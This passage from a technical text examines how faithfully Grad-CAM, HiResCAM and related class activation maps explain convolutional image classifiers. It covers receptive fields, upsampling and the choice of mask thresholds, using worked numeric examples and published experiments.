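The two values still add up to 6 only because the activations are equal. If the activations were 3 and 1, the score would still be 6, but the Grad-CAM values would be 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Averaging can also hide a negative contribution. If both activations were 3 and the location weights were 2 and −1, the second cell would lower the score by 3, but Grad-CAM would give both cells 1.5.

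Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this averaging as the problem and proposed to leave it out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell and then adds up the channels:

$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \, A_{ij}^k$$

In the first example this gives (6, 0), and with location weights of 2 and −1 it gives (6, −3). Both are correct.

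Their proof covers any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer, provided that one reads the last convolutional layer. The score is then

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^{c,k} A_{ij}^k$$

with a separate weight for each cell. The gradient with respect to an activation is simply its weight, so every product in HiResCAM is one of the terms the network itself adds up to get the score. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights of a feature map with their average, which breaks the correspondence. Each weighted feature map in Grad-CAM has to keep the pattern of the original or invert all of it, because a single number can't raise one part and lower another.

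Draelos and Carin also prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps when the network has average pooling and one linear layer, and they name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. Using HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM, as their title advises, therefore makes no difference when reading ResNet-18 at layer4 or EfficientNet-B0 at its final features block.

The experiments comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM used a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 modified to avoid the pooling, because otherwise the two methods would have produced the same maps. Both networks were trained on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 classes of objects. The experiments measured how far each map was from the locations the model used. For Grad-CAM, the mean distance for a class ranged from 0.63 (sofa) to 3.03 (airplane) on the ResNet and from 0.70 (potted plant) to 2.80 (airplane) on the DenseNet. For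 HiResCAM, it was always 0.

HiResCAM's distances are zero by construction, because the proof establishes that its map is the set of locations the model used, so the experiment compares HiResCAM with itself. The Grad-CAM figures are informative, but their size is hard to picture. They are L2 distances, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If the maps run from 0 to 1, a distance of 3 could come from nine entries that are each wrong by 1 while the rest are correct.

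Their other tests show the direction of the error more clearly. They showed 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet to crowd workers, who didn't know which method had made which map. In 16 of the 20 classes, workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger in 71% of answers and the other method's in 14%. Potted plants were the main exception, at 22% and 68%.

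Grad-CAM also outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM. Its average overlap with the true outlines was 31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet, and 29.4% versus 28.9% on the DenseNet. But Draelos and Carin argue that one should never judge an explanation by how well it covers the object. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map has to highlight the water and will overlap badly with the boat.

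Their medical examples show why a spread-out highlight could matter. On chest scans, Grad-CAM maps for two lung findings highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM maps for the same model and scans highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a sound model. However, these few chosen cases don't show how often this happens.

### A network with a blind region

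The small example had a cell with a location weight of zero. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built the same situation into a full-sized network, so one can measure how much of a map falls on parts of the image the network can't use.

They begin with a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block of cells) and one linear layer with a separate weight for each location. All weights that connect to the lower half of the grid are zero, so the lower half of the image has no influence on the output, apart from a narrow strip at the border. The other weights are random, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of a cell satisfies

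$$\mathbb{E}\left[ L_{ij} \right] \ge \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \, \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert$$

Here the grid has $h$ by $w$ cells before the pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it, and $\lVert m \rVert$ measures the brightness of the image patch that feeds the cell. The right side is positive unless the patch is completely black. It does not depend on which half of the grid the cell is in, so equally bright patches get the same guarantee whether or not the network can use them.

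The theorem describes a random, untrained network, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge as the main limitation of their analysis. In such a network, the weighted sum in a blind cell averages zero and is as likely to be negative as positive. The expected value of the finished map is positive because the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a given blind cell will usually have a positive value in the map.

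They defend the single linear layer by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But ResNet puts average pooling before that layer, which makes all location weights equal, so the final grid cannot have a blind region. They leave extending the work to ResNet-like networks for the future.

For a trained network, they used a version of VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. They removed its last pooling step, leaving a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently zeroed all connections from the lower nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. The five remaining rows draw on pixels well below their own position, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no path to the output. The network still classified reasonably well, with 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet against 71.5% for the same design without the blind region.

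Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. They made one set by stacking pieces of two ImageNet photographs and the other by having an image generator draw one animal above another. They divided the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) of the map's blind part by that of the whole map.

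| Method | Stacked photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Since nothing in the blind part can affect the output, the correct score is 0. An even map would score 49%, the square root of 0.24, so Grad-CAM favours the visible part. Squaring Grad-CAM's scores shows that the blind part holds about 5% of the map's squared values. The error also varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points on the stacked photographs. The second animal barely shows in some maps but is prominent enough to mislead in others.

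Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM find their weights without gradients, by running the network on altered images or with a feature map removed, and they do about as badly as Grad-CAM. All the failing methods give each feature map one weight for the whole grid. If a feature map responds to fur, and fur in the visible part counts towards the class, the method also highlights fur in the blind part.

HiResCAM gets its zero because the gradient is zero in every disconnected cell, but it has the opposite fault of omitting regions that can affect the score. All nine lower rows of cells are disconnected, so after upsampling the map is blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no effect on the score. The other 37% lies beneath disconnected cells but can still affect the score through the cells above it. Someone who uses the map to choose what to perturb will never select these regions.

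### Which cases are exposed

A Grad-CAM map accounts exactly for the class score only if the path from the target layer to the score consists of just average pooling and one linear layer.

| Network and reading point | Grad-CAM exact | HiResCAM exact |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, output of layer4 | yes | yes (same map) |
| EfficientNet-B0, output of the final features block | yes | yes (same map) |
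| One linear layer with location weights, no pooling | no | yes |
| VGG-16 or AlexNet, several fully connected layers | no | no |
| ResNet-18, layer1 to layer3 | no | no |
| ResNet-18, a convolution inside the last block | no | no |
| Vision transformer, usual reading point | no | no |

If several fully connected layers or further convolutions lie between the chosen layer and the class score, the path includes ReLUs, and neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM gives the effect of removing a cell. Suppose two cells each have an activation of 2 and the score is $\max(0, a_1 + a_2 - 3)$, which equals 1. Both gradients are 1, so both methods assign 2 to each cell, for a total of 4. Setting either cell to zero lowers the score by 1, and setting both to zero also lowers it by 1. Each map value is therefore twice the effect of removing that cell, and the separate effects do not sum to the effect of removing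 both.

Draelos and Carin state that HiResCAM has no guarantee in such networks, and that they knew of no gradient-based method that was both reliably class-specific and faithful for every architecture and layer. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network to suit the explanation, either one with average pooling and a linear layer, or one with a single fully connected layer together with HiResCAM. This advice is easier to follow before training than afterwards.

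Vision transformers cut the image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and exchange information between tokens through attention. Many of them compute the class scores from one extra token that belongs to no patch. In these networks, the patch tokens that leave the last block don't affect the scores, so their gradients are zero and a map computed from them would be blank. The map therefore has to use tokens from before the last attention step, and *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* recommends the first normalisation layer inside the last block. The package then arranges the patch tokens in a grid and computes the map as usual. This map is only a first-order estimate, because the last attention step and further non-linear layers come between those tokens and the class score. A transformer that instead averages its patch tokens and applies one linear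 layer does meet the condition for exactness, if the map uses the tokens that go into the average.

An inexact map may still be useful, but no calculation guarantees its quality, so experiments are needed to test it.

### What comparisons between layers find

Earlier layers give higher-resolution maps. A map from layer2 of ResNet-18 has 784 cells, compared with 49 from layer4, and could follow the outline of an object much more closely. However, maps from earlier layers don't account exactly for the class score, and they usually distinguish less well between classes.

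*Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Plumbley and Wang, 2026) uses Grad-CAM and LayerCAM to compare all four stages of a ResNet-34 that recognises people by their voices. LayerCAM, like HiResCAM, weights each cell by its own gradient. Both methods carry over from photographs because the network's input is a spectrogram, a picture of a sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other.

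In their first test, they joined a second of speech from speaker A to a second from speaker B and computed a map for each speaker in turn. At the last stage, 76% of the Grad-CAM map fell on A's half when A was the target and 20% when B was. At the first stage the figures were 50% and 53%, so the choice of speaker made almost no difference. LayerCAM distinguished the speakers only weakly at both stages, with figures of 58% and 48% at the last one. The test used a single pair of speakers, but the result agrees with what Selvaraju and colleagues saw in photographs.

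The second test removed the parts of each spectrogram where the map values were highest, up to half of the input, and recorded the fall in recognition accuracy. It skipped any part with a map value below 0.2. A fall in accuracy counts more toward the score when little of the input is missing, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 10.14 | 9.40 | 8.90 | 10.12 |
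| LayerCAM | 15.50 | 12.58 | 10.27 | 9.52 |

By this measure, Grad-CAM does as well at the first stage as at the last, and LayerCAM at the first stage does best. But neither first-stage map distinguished the two speakers.

Xu and colleagues think their score favours early layers for the wrong reason. Maps from early layers are fine-grained and follow the frequency bands where a voice has most of its energy, while maps from late layers are coarse blobs that also cover silence. When a tenth of the spectrogram is removed using each map, more speech is lost with the early one, so accuracy falls further whichever speaker the map was meant to explain. Similarly, a map of a photograph might simply follow edges and texture. Deleting those hurts almost any prediction, so the damage doesn't show that the map marks the evidence for a particular class.

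The small advantage of Grad-CAM over LayerCAM at the last stage may not transfer to image classifiers either. Xu and colleagues print a LayerCAM formula identical to HiResCAM's, which on an ordinary ResNet-18 would give the same map as Grad-CAM at layer4. The difference in their results means that the speaker network's final layers treat positions unequally, or that the code kept only positive gradients, as LayerCAM usually does.

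Some users avoid the choice by combining layers. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* averages the maps if the user names several target layers, and suggests this for people who are unsure which layer will work best. It also includes RefineCAM, which merges maps from several layers into a sharper one. The averaged map may well look better and may even pick better regions to perturb, but its cells no longer add up to the class score. Someone who switches to it from ResNet-18's layer4 map loses that property, and has to perturb the image to find out whether the averaged map picks better regions.

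## From a cell of the map to the pixels beneath it

When a Grad-CAM map of 7 by 7 cells is laid over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a tile of 32 by 32 pixels. In the original CAM method, Zhou and colleagues proposed "simply upsampling" the map to find the relevant regions of the image. Upsampling assumes that a cell's contribution to the class score comes from the pixels in its own tile. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this "a huge leap of trust", but accepts it as roughly right because convolutional networks preserve local information.

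The exact accounting in the previous section applies to cells and doesn't need this assumption. Perturbing an image does, because a perturbation changes pixels.

### How much of the image a cell depends on

A cell's receptive field grows with every layer that looks at neighbouring positions. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width:

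$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. A filter three cells wide adds two cells to the field, and the width of each added cell in pixels is the product of the earlier layers' strides. A shortcut connection doesn't change the result, because the longest path through the network determines the field's width.

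For ResNet-18 the sum goes as follows.

| Reading point | Pixels added | Receptive field | Tile per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution (7 wide, stride 2) | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Max pooling (3 wide, stride 2) | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| layer1 (four convolutions, 3 wide) | 32 | 43 | 4 |
| layer2 (four, the first with stride 2) | 56 | 99 | 8 |
| layer3 (likewise) | 112 | 211 | 16 |
| layer4 (likewise) | 224 | 435 | 32 |

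At layer4 the receptive field is 435 pixels wide, nearly twice the width of the image. It covers the whole image for 36 of the 49 cells. For the other 13, in the top row and the left column, it misses only a strip six pixels wide at the opposite edge. Earlier layers have smaller fields but also smaller tiles, so even at layer1 the field is almost 11 times as wide as the tile, compared with almost 14 times at layer4.

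The same arithmetic gives the centre of each field. Araujo and colleagues show that when every filter has an odd width and matching padding, as in ResNet-18, the centres start at the first pixel and lie one total stride apart. In ResNet-18 they fall at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192, the top left corners of the tiles. The usual resizing instead puts each cell's value at the middle of its tile, so the heatmap is shifted about 16 pixels down and to the right of the field centres. That shift could matter for a small lesion on a scan, though it hardly matters for a dog that fills the frame.

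### Squeeze-and-excitation

The convolutions of EfficientNet-B0 reach further still, since the formula gives a field of 851 pixels at the final features block. The network also has a second route by which distant pixels can affect a cell. Each of its 16 main blocks contains a squeeze-and-excitation unit, which averages every channel over the whole grid, passes the averages through two small layers, and produces one factor between 0 and 1 for each channel. It then multiplies the whole channel by that factor:

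$$\tilde{A}_{ij}^k = g_k\left(\bar{A}^1, \dots, \bar{A}^K\right) A_{ij}^k$$

where $g_k$ is the factor for channel $k$ and $K$ is the number of channels in the block.

Suppose a cell has an activation of 2 and the factor for its channel is 0.5, so the unit outputs 1. Painting over a far corner of the photograph changes the averages and might raise the factor to 0.6. The unit then outputs 1.2 for that cell, although nothing near the cell has changed. The first of these units acts on a grid of 112 by 112 cells, so from there on every cell depends on every pixel, even while the convolutional field is still small.

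Batch normalisation also computes averages, but only during training. Araujo and colleagues note that its receptive field is then the whole image, while in a trained network it uses fixed values and does not enlarge the receptive field. A squeeze-and-excitation unit still computes new averages for every image after training.

This global influence may be weak in practice. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026), which studies models that predict a function from scattered points, found that one model connects all its inputs in principle but responds mostly to nearby ones after training. The factor in EfficientNet-B0 is also a single number per channel, so it can strengthen or weaken a pattern everywhere at once but can't move it to another cell.

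### Why the maps often look right

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field have far more influence than pixels at its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting paths. In a stack of layers whose weights are all equal, a pixel's influence on a cell is proportional to the number of routes from one to the other. With filters two positions wide along a single line, four layers give path counts of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Adding more layers brings the counts closer to a bell curve, whose standard deviation for $n$ layers of width $k$ is

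$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n (k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

With 24 layers of width 3, for example, the theoretical field is 49 positions wide, but $\sigma$ is only 4, so about 95% of the influence comes from the middle third. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the width of the bell curve grows only with the square root of that number. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field, and measure each pixel's influence by the gradient of the cell with respect to that pixel.

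Training widens the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Its top cells had a theoretical field 505 pixels across. Their effective field grew from about 100 pixels across at the start of training to about 150 by the end.

In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) computed the gradient of the central layer4 cell in PyTorch's trained ResNet-18 with respect to each pixel in a set of bird photographs. They kept the positive values, averaged them over the photographs and fitted a bell-shaped surface. Its standard deviation was 77 pixels horizontally and 74 vertically.

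This is much narrower than 435 pixels but much wider than a tile. According to the fitted surface, the 32-pixel tile under the central cell accounts for about 4% of the influence inside the image, compared with 2% if the influence were spread evenly over all 49 tiles. The measurement gives little support to the idea that a cell depends mainly on its own tile, though the fit isn't perfect and averaging over many photographs may hide a narrower pattern in each one.

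Some published figures make the area that influences a cell look smaller because the test images were larger. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) found that half of the influence on the central cell of a ResNet-101 came from 3.2% of the image, and 99% from 22.4%. But those images were 1,024 pixels wide, so 3.2% is a square about 183 pixels wide, which would cover two thirds of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

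Newer designs concentrate influence less. In the same comparison, a network with filters up to 31 cells wide drew half its influence from 43% of the image, and *CAM Back Again* (2024) also finds that recent convolutional networks have much larger effective fields than ResNets. Using an earlier stage of an older network doesn't make the effective field much smaller relative to the tile. From one stage to the next, the tile grows by the same factor as the stride, and *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) found on 5,000 photographs that the effective field of a ResNet-50 grows by roughly that factor too.

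Yet Grad-CAM maps do locate objects fairly well, because the activation an object causes moves with it, even when each cell has a wide receptive field. When a dog moves 32 pixels to the right, its activation pattern moves about one cell to the right, so the brightest cells tend to lie over the dog. Their brightness can still depend on the grass, the lead and the person holding it. A map can therefore show where the dog is without accurately showing how much of the score would be lost if the dog's pixels were removed.

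### What interpolation adds

A finished heatmap looks smooth because it has been resized. In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out that a 224 by 224 image has 1,024 times as many values as a 7 by 7 map, so interpolation generates 99.9% of the displayed values.

Bilinear interpolation spreads each value to the centres of the neighbouring tiles. If a single cell has the value 1 and all the others are 0, the heatmap shows a blob 64 pixels wide, and the contour at half its height is a rounded diamond 32 pixels across. Every isolated cell produces this same outline, though a viewer might mistake it for the edge of something in the photograph.

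Even for the same network and photograph, the borders of a coloured region also depend on whether the ReLU comes before or after interpolation. If a cell of 1 lies next to a cell of −1, applying the ReLU first turns the −1 into 0, and the colour fades out 32 pixels from the first cell's centre. Interpolating first makes the colour end 16 pixels from that centre.

The heatmap gives adjacent pixels within a tile almost identical colours, even when the network is not equally sensitive to them. A filter three positions wide that moves two at a time uses some positions more often than others. In two dimensions, a position can fall under one, two or four placements of the filter. Kim, Choi and colleagues found that this leaves a checkerboard pattern in the sensitivity of ResNets, so adjacent pixels can differ a good deal in their influence on the output. They call the least influential pixels partially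 dead.

Jalwana and colleagues tried to replace interpolated values with computed ones. Their method runs the network on several enlarged copies of the photograph, up to about 1,000 pixels wide, and skips any copy that changes the predicted class. It then averages the activations and gradients before combining them. At the largest size, a ResNet's map has around 31 cells per side instead of 7, and each cell's field covers a smaller share of the picture. The method reduced errors in the pointing game by up to 27.5%. But because the map is averaged over several runs, it no longer accounts exactly for the original photograph's score.

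### Empty cells over pixels that matter

A cell of the map can be empty even though pixels beneath it influence the output. For the network with a blind region built by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the HiResCAM map is empty over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no influence on the output.

Receptive field arithmetic explains both figures. Each cell of the network's final grid lies over a tile 16 pixels high, so the lowest row of cells still connected to the output, the fifth, lies over pixel rows 65 to 80. Interpolation spreads its colour halfway into the next tile, so the map is empty from row 89 down. But each cell in the fifth row has a receptive field 196 pixels across, which reaches down to row 170. The unused part of the image therefore starts at row 171, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found by tracing the connections backwards.

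The pixels in the 82 rows in between can still affect the score. Many of them may have only a weak influence because they are far from the centre of any connected cell's receptive field, but the map doesn't show which ones.

### Which pixels can silence a cell

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, attack the locality assumption with an experiment on single cells. FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation) adapts a technique for adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to change a network's output. To find the pixels behind one cell of a 7 by 7 grid, it takes these steps:

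1. Measure the total size of the cell's activations across all channels.
2. Compute the gradient of that total with respect to every pixel.
3. Change the image by a small step in the direction that lowers the total, by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at any pixel.
4. Repeat, 500 times by default.
5. Take the difference between the altered image and the original, blur it slightly and display it as a map.

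When a ResNet-101 was given a photograph of a bear, some cells gave maps centred on a local part such as the head or an ear, while others gave maps that spread over the body and the background. Zhang and Günther also compared three face recognition networks of increasing depth on a face in profile. In the shallowest, each cell of the top row corresponded to a fairly fixed area nearby, but in the two deeper networks the top cells drew on the centre of the face.

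They conclude that stretching a map over the image is unreliable for deep networks. The receptive field formula already contradicts the strict version of the assumption, that only the pixels beneath a cell affect it. Their pictures also show that in a trained network the influential pixels can lie mostly elsewhere, so the map may be displaced as well as blurred.

The evidence is limited, though, to pictures for one photograph and one face, with no measurement of how far the influence typically spreads. Optimising the alteration also favours the most efficient way to deactivate a cell, which may involve adding a pattern that suppresses it rather than removing the one that activated it. The measurements by Kim, Choi and colleagues don't show the same trend with depth either. Their fitted standard deviation was about 60 pixels for ResNet-101, 75 for ResNet-18 and 97 for ResNet-34. The two experiments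 measure different things on different networks, so both may be right, but they aren't enough to establish a general rule that deeper networks are less local.

Zhang and Günther also tested a version of FAME for whole predictions, which lowers the class score instead of a cell's activations. They used five photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and removed the pixels that each method ranked highest. In this test, a higher score means the network's performance fell faster.

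| Method | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.04 | 2.26 |
| HiResCAM | 0.27 | 1.04 | 2.26 |
| FAME | 0.43 | 1.15 | 2.17 |

Working directly with pixels helps most when the region is small. When the region covers half the image, Grad-CAM does slightly better. FAME is also slow because it needs hundreds of forward and backward passes, while Grad-CAM needs one.

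### When a cue's effect leaves its place

Wide receptive fields allow information to spread across the grid. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured whether the information that matters for the prediction actually spreads. They took an image $x$ with a visual cue, such as the water behind a bird, and made a matching image $x'$ without the cue. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowered the class score.

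They then ran the network on both images. At a chosen layer $l$, they took the run on the original image and replaced the activations in the cells beneath the cue with those from the run without it. The remaining layers processed this mixture and gave a new class score $S_c^{(l)}$. Wang and Lu define the cue's withdrawability at that layer as

$$W_l = \frac{S_c(x) - S_c^{(l)}}{S_c(x) - S_c(x')}$$

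A value of 1 means replacing those cells has the same effect on the score as removing the cue from the image, and 0 means replacing them has no effect. A second measure, locality, is the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies in the cells beneath the cue.

The test images came from two collections with built-in shortcuts. The background tends to match the type of bird in Waterbirds, while both the background and a second object tend to match the type of car in UrbanCars. In most pairs, locality fell first, while replacing the cells still worked. Later, withdrawability also fell and stayed low, a stage Wang and Lu call evidence lock-in.

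| Collection | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional stage, which is well past these depths. At that stage, changing the cells beneath a cue usually no longer undoes the cue's effect.

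The percentages depend on how low withdrawability has to fall to count, a threshold that Wang and Lu set on validation images. They therefore checked the onset against a separate outcome, using it to decide where to repair a network's dependence on the cue and then measuring accuracy on the group of images where the network did worst. The onset marks a real change in the network, since with ResNet-50 the best repair before lock-in gave an accuracy 7.4 points higher than the best repair after it on Waterbirds, and 6.1 points higher on UrbanCars.

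Two features of the design limit what the experiment shows about Grad-CAM. The networks were trained on data with strong shortcuts, and many of the cues were whole backgrounds, not the compact regions that a heatmap usually highlights. The experiment also replaced only the cells directly beneath the cue, so a slightly wider selection might have recovered more of the effect. The claim in the paper's subtitle that classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed" refers to removal inside the network. Removing the cue's pixels from the image does remove its effect, by Wang and Lu's definition of the effect.

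### The exact decomposition, applied to pixels

For ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, the signed cells $G_{ij}^c$ still add up to the class score minus its constant, for any image. This includes a perturbed one, so subtracting the two sums gives the exact effect of a perturbation:

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x') = \sum_{i,j} \left( G_{ij}^c(x) - G_{ij}^c(x') \right)$$

The sum runs over all 49 cells because a change to one patch of pixels can alter all of them. Predicting the effect from the original map alone means adding up $G_{ij}^c(x)$ over the cells above the patch. This prediction is guaranteed to be correct only if those cells fall to zero and no other cell changes. Neither condition normally holds, because a grey square still produces activations and the receptive fields of neighbouring cells include it.

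Suppose the cells above a patch add up to 3, the rest add up to 2, and the constant is zero. The class score is 5, and going by the map, painting over the patch should lower it by 3. After the painting, the cells above the patch add up to 1 and the rest add up to 0.5, so the score has fallen by 3.5. The prediction was close only because two errors partly cancelled. The total above the patch fell by 2 instead of 3, and the total elsewhere fell by 1.5 instead of staying the same.

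The share of the effect that came from the cells above the patch, 2 out of 3.5 or 57%, is Wang and Lu's withdrawability at the last layer. Anyone who perturbs an image and saves both signed grids can compute it without running the network again. A share near 100% means the effect arose almost entirely in the cells above the perturbed pixels, while a low share means most of it arose in cells displayed over other parts of the photograph.

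## Turning the map into a mask

A Grad-CAM map gives every cell a value, but a perturbation requires a list of pixels to change. Selecting them requires a threshold for how high a cell's value must be, which the Grad-CAM calculation doesn't provide. One threshold can select a region several times larger than another.

### The main rules

Most published masks come from one of these rules, or from two of them in combination:

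- Keep every cell whose value is at least a set fraction of the map's maximum, such as the 15% that Selvaraju and colleagues used to locate objects. This fixes how faint a cell may be relative to the peak, and the area can be anything.
- Keep a set share of the image, the top $q$% of pixels. This fixes the area, and the lowest accepted value can be anything.
- Derive the cut from the histogram of values. Otsu's method tries every cut and picks the one that maximises $n_1 n_2 (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their means. This fixes neither the area nor the lowest value.
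- Keep only the largest connected piece of whatever another rule selected. This fixes the number of regions at one.
- Make no cut, and use the graded values themselves as a soft mask.

Suppose a normalised map of 49 cells has single cells at 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, five cells at 0.2, and forty cells spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The table applies the rules, and two less common ones, to this map. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) keeps every pixel above the map's median when it compares X-ray classifiers. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) keeps the brightest pixels that together hold 75% of the map's total.

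| Rule | Cells kept | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15% of the maximum | 9 | 18% |
| At least 50% of the maximum | 3 | 6% |
| Otsu's method | 3 | 6% |
| Top 20% | 10 | 20% |
| Above the median | 24 | 49% |
| 75% of the total | 16 | 33% |

The top-20% rule requires a tenth cell, and the only cells left have values below 0.1, which are negligible on this map. Raising the cut from 20% to 21% of the maximum shrinks the mask from nine cells to four, and testing for "more than" 50% instead of "at least" 50% keeps two cells instead of three. Otsu's criterion is about 67 for three cells, 63 for two and 61 for four, so it selects three cells by a small margin.

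The last two rules in the table depend on the faint cells. If all forty faint cells were exactly zero, as the ReLU can make them, the median would also be zero. The median rule would then keep nine cells instead of 24, and the 75% rule would keep five instead of 16.

The largest connected piece has the most cells, but it may not include the strongest one. If the cell at 1.0 is alone in a corner and the other eight cells above 15% touch each other, the rule discards the peak of the map. If an image shows two dogs standing apart, the rule drops one of them. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, abandoned the rule in the second version of their benchmark because it assumes that the object is large. They now draw a box around every piece and count the best match. Finding the best match requires knowing the right answer. Someone choosing what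 to perturb doesn't know it and would do better to keep all the pieces.

### What the choice does to a perturbation

If the mask threshold is a fraction of the map's maximum, the perturbed area varies between images and models. At 50%, the example map gives a mask of three cells, while another network's flatter map of the same photograph might give twenty. Blanking out twenty tiles will usually change the output more than blanking out three, even if the twenty were badly chosen, so we can't tell from the two effects which map highlighted the more important region.

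In an early experiment from *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) blacked out all pixels where a heatmap was below 5% of its maximum, filled the gaps by inpainting, and classified what remained. The network's accuracy on bird photographs fell from 88% to 67% with masks from one standard method, but only to 84% with masks from their own method, which uses five heatmaps per image. Five heatmaps may well leave more of the bird visible than one does, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the maps from their area.

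A rule based on the maximum also lets one extreme cell decide the fate of all the others. If the top cell of the example had been twice as strong before normalisation, the next three would now stand at 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15, and the 15% mask would shrink from nine cells to four, although eight of the nine hadn't changed. *LID 2020* (2020), a report on a competition in learning from incomplete labels, describes how a team from Seoul National University dealt with this instability by measuring against a percentile of the map instead. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) gives the formula, with the 90th percentile in place of the maximum:

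$$F' = \frac{F - \min(F)}{\mathrm{Pct}_{90}\left(F - \min(F)\right)}$$

In the example, the 90th percentile is 0.2, so a threshold at half that value is about 0.1 and keeps nine cells, however strong the peak is.

Selecting a fixed share of pixels gives every mask the same area, but it selects a region even when the map provides no basis for choosing one. The top-20% rule still takes ten cells from a flat map. If only four cells are positive after the ReLU, the rule adds six cells whose value is zero. A sorting routine may take the zeros that come first in memory, which lie along the top edge of the picture.

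A threshold set at a fraction of the maximum doesn't solve this problem, because the highest cell always passes. After normalisation, even a class with a very low score gets a mask. For ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, the signed cells are in units of the class score, so one can instead keep the cells that contribute at least, say, 0.1 to the score, and accept an empty mask when there are none. With any rule, recording the area of each mask next to the measured effect is useful, because a fair comparison needs a perturbation of the same size elsewhere in the image.

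### Before or after upsampling

Thresholding the 49 cells and then enlarging them gives a mask made of 32-pixel squares, and nine cells cover exactly 9,216 pixels. Enlarging the map first and thresholding the pixels gives smooth outlines and a different area. For a single cell of 1 surrounded by zeros, bilinear interpolation and a cut at $t$ select a region of this size, in units of one tile:

$$4\left(1 - t + t \ln t\right)$$

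At a 50% threshold this is 0.61 tiles, or about 630 pixels, and at 15% it is 2.26 tiles, or about 2,300 pixels. Thresholding first would have given 1,024 pixels in both cases. The order therefore matters most for small, isolated regions and less for a large region, where only the border moves.

For a fixed share of pixels, thresholding before or after upsampling selects nearly the same area. Thresholding first is less precise because each cell covers about 2% of the image, so a 20% target becomes ten cells, or 20.4%. Thresholding after upsampling can match the target almost exactly, but the position of the mask's border within a cell then depends only on interpolation.

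Neither order is right in general. Thresholding the cells before upsampling ties the mask to a definite set of values, so one can compare their sum with the measured change in the class score. Thresholding the pixels after upsampling avoids sharp corners, which may themselves affect the network's output.

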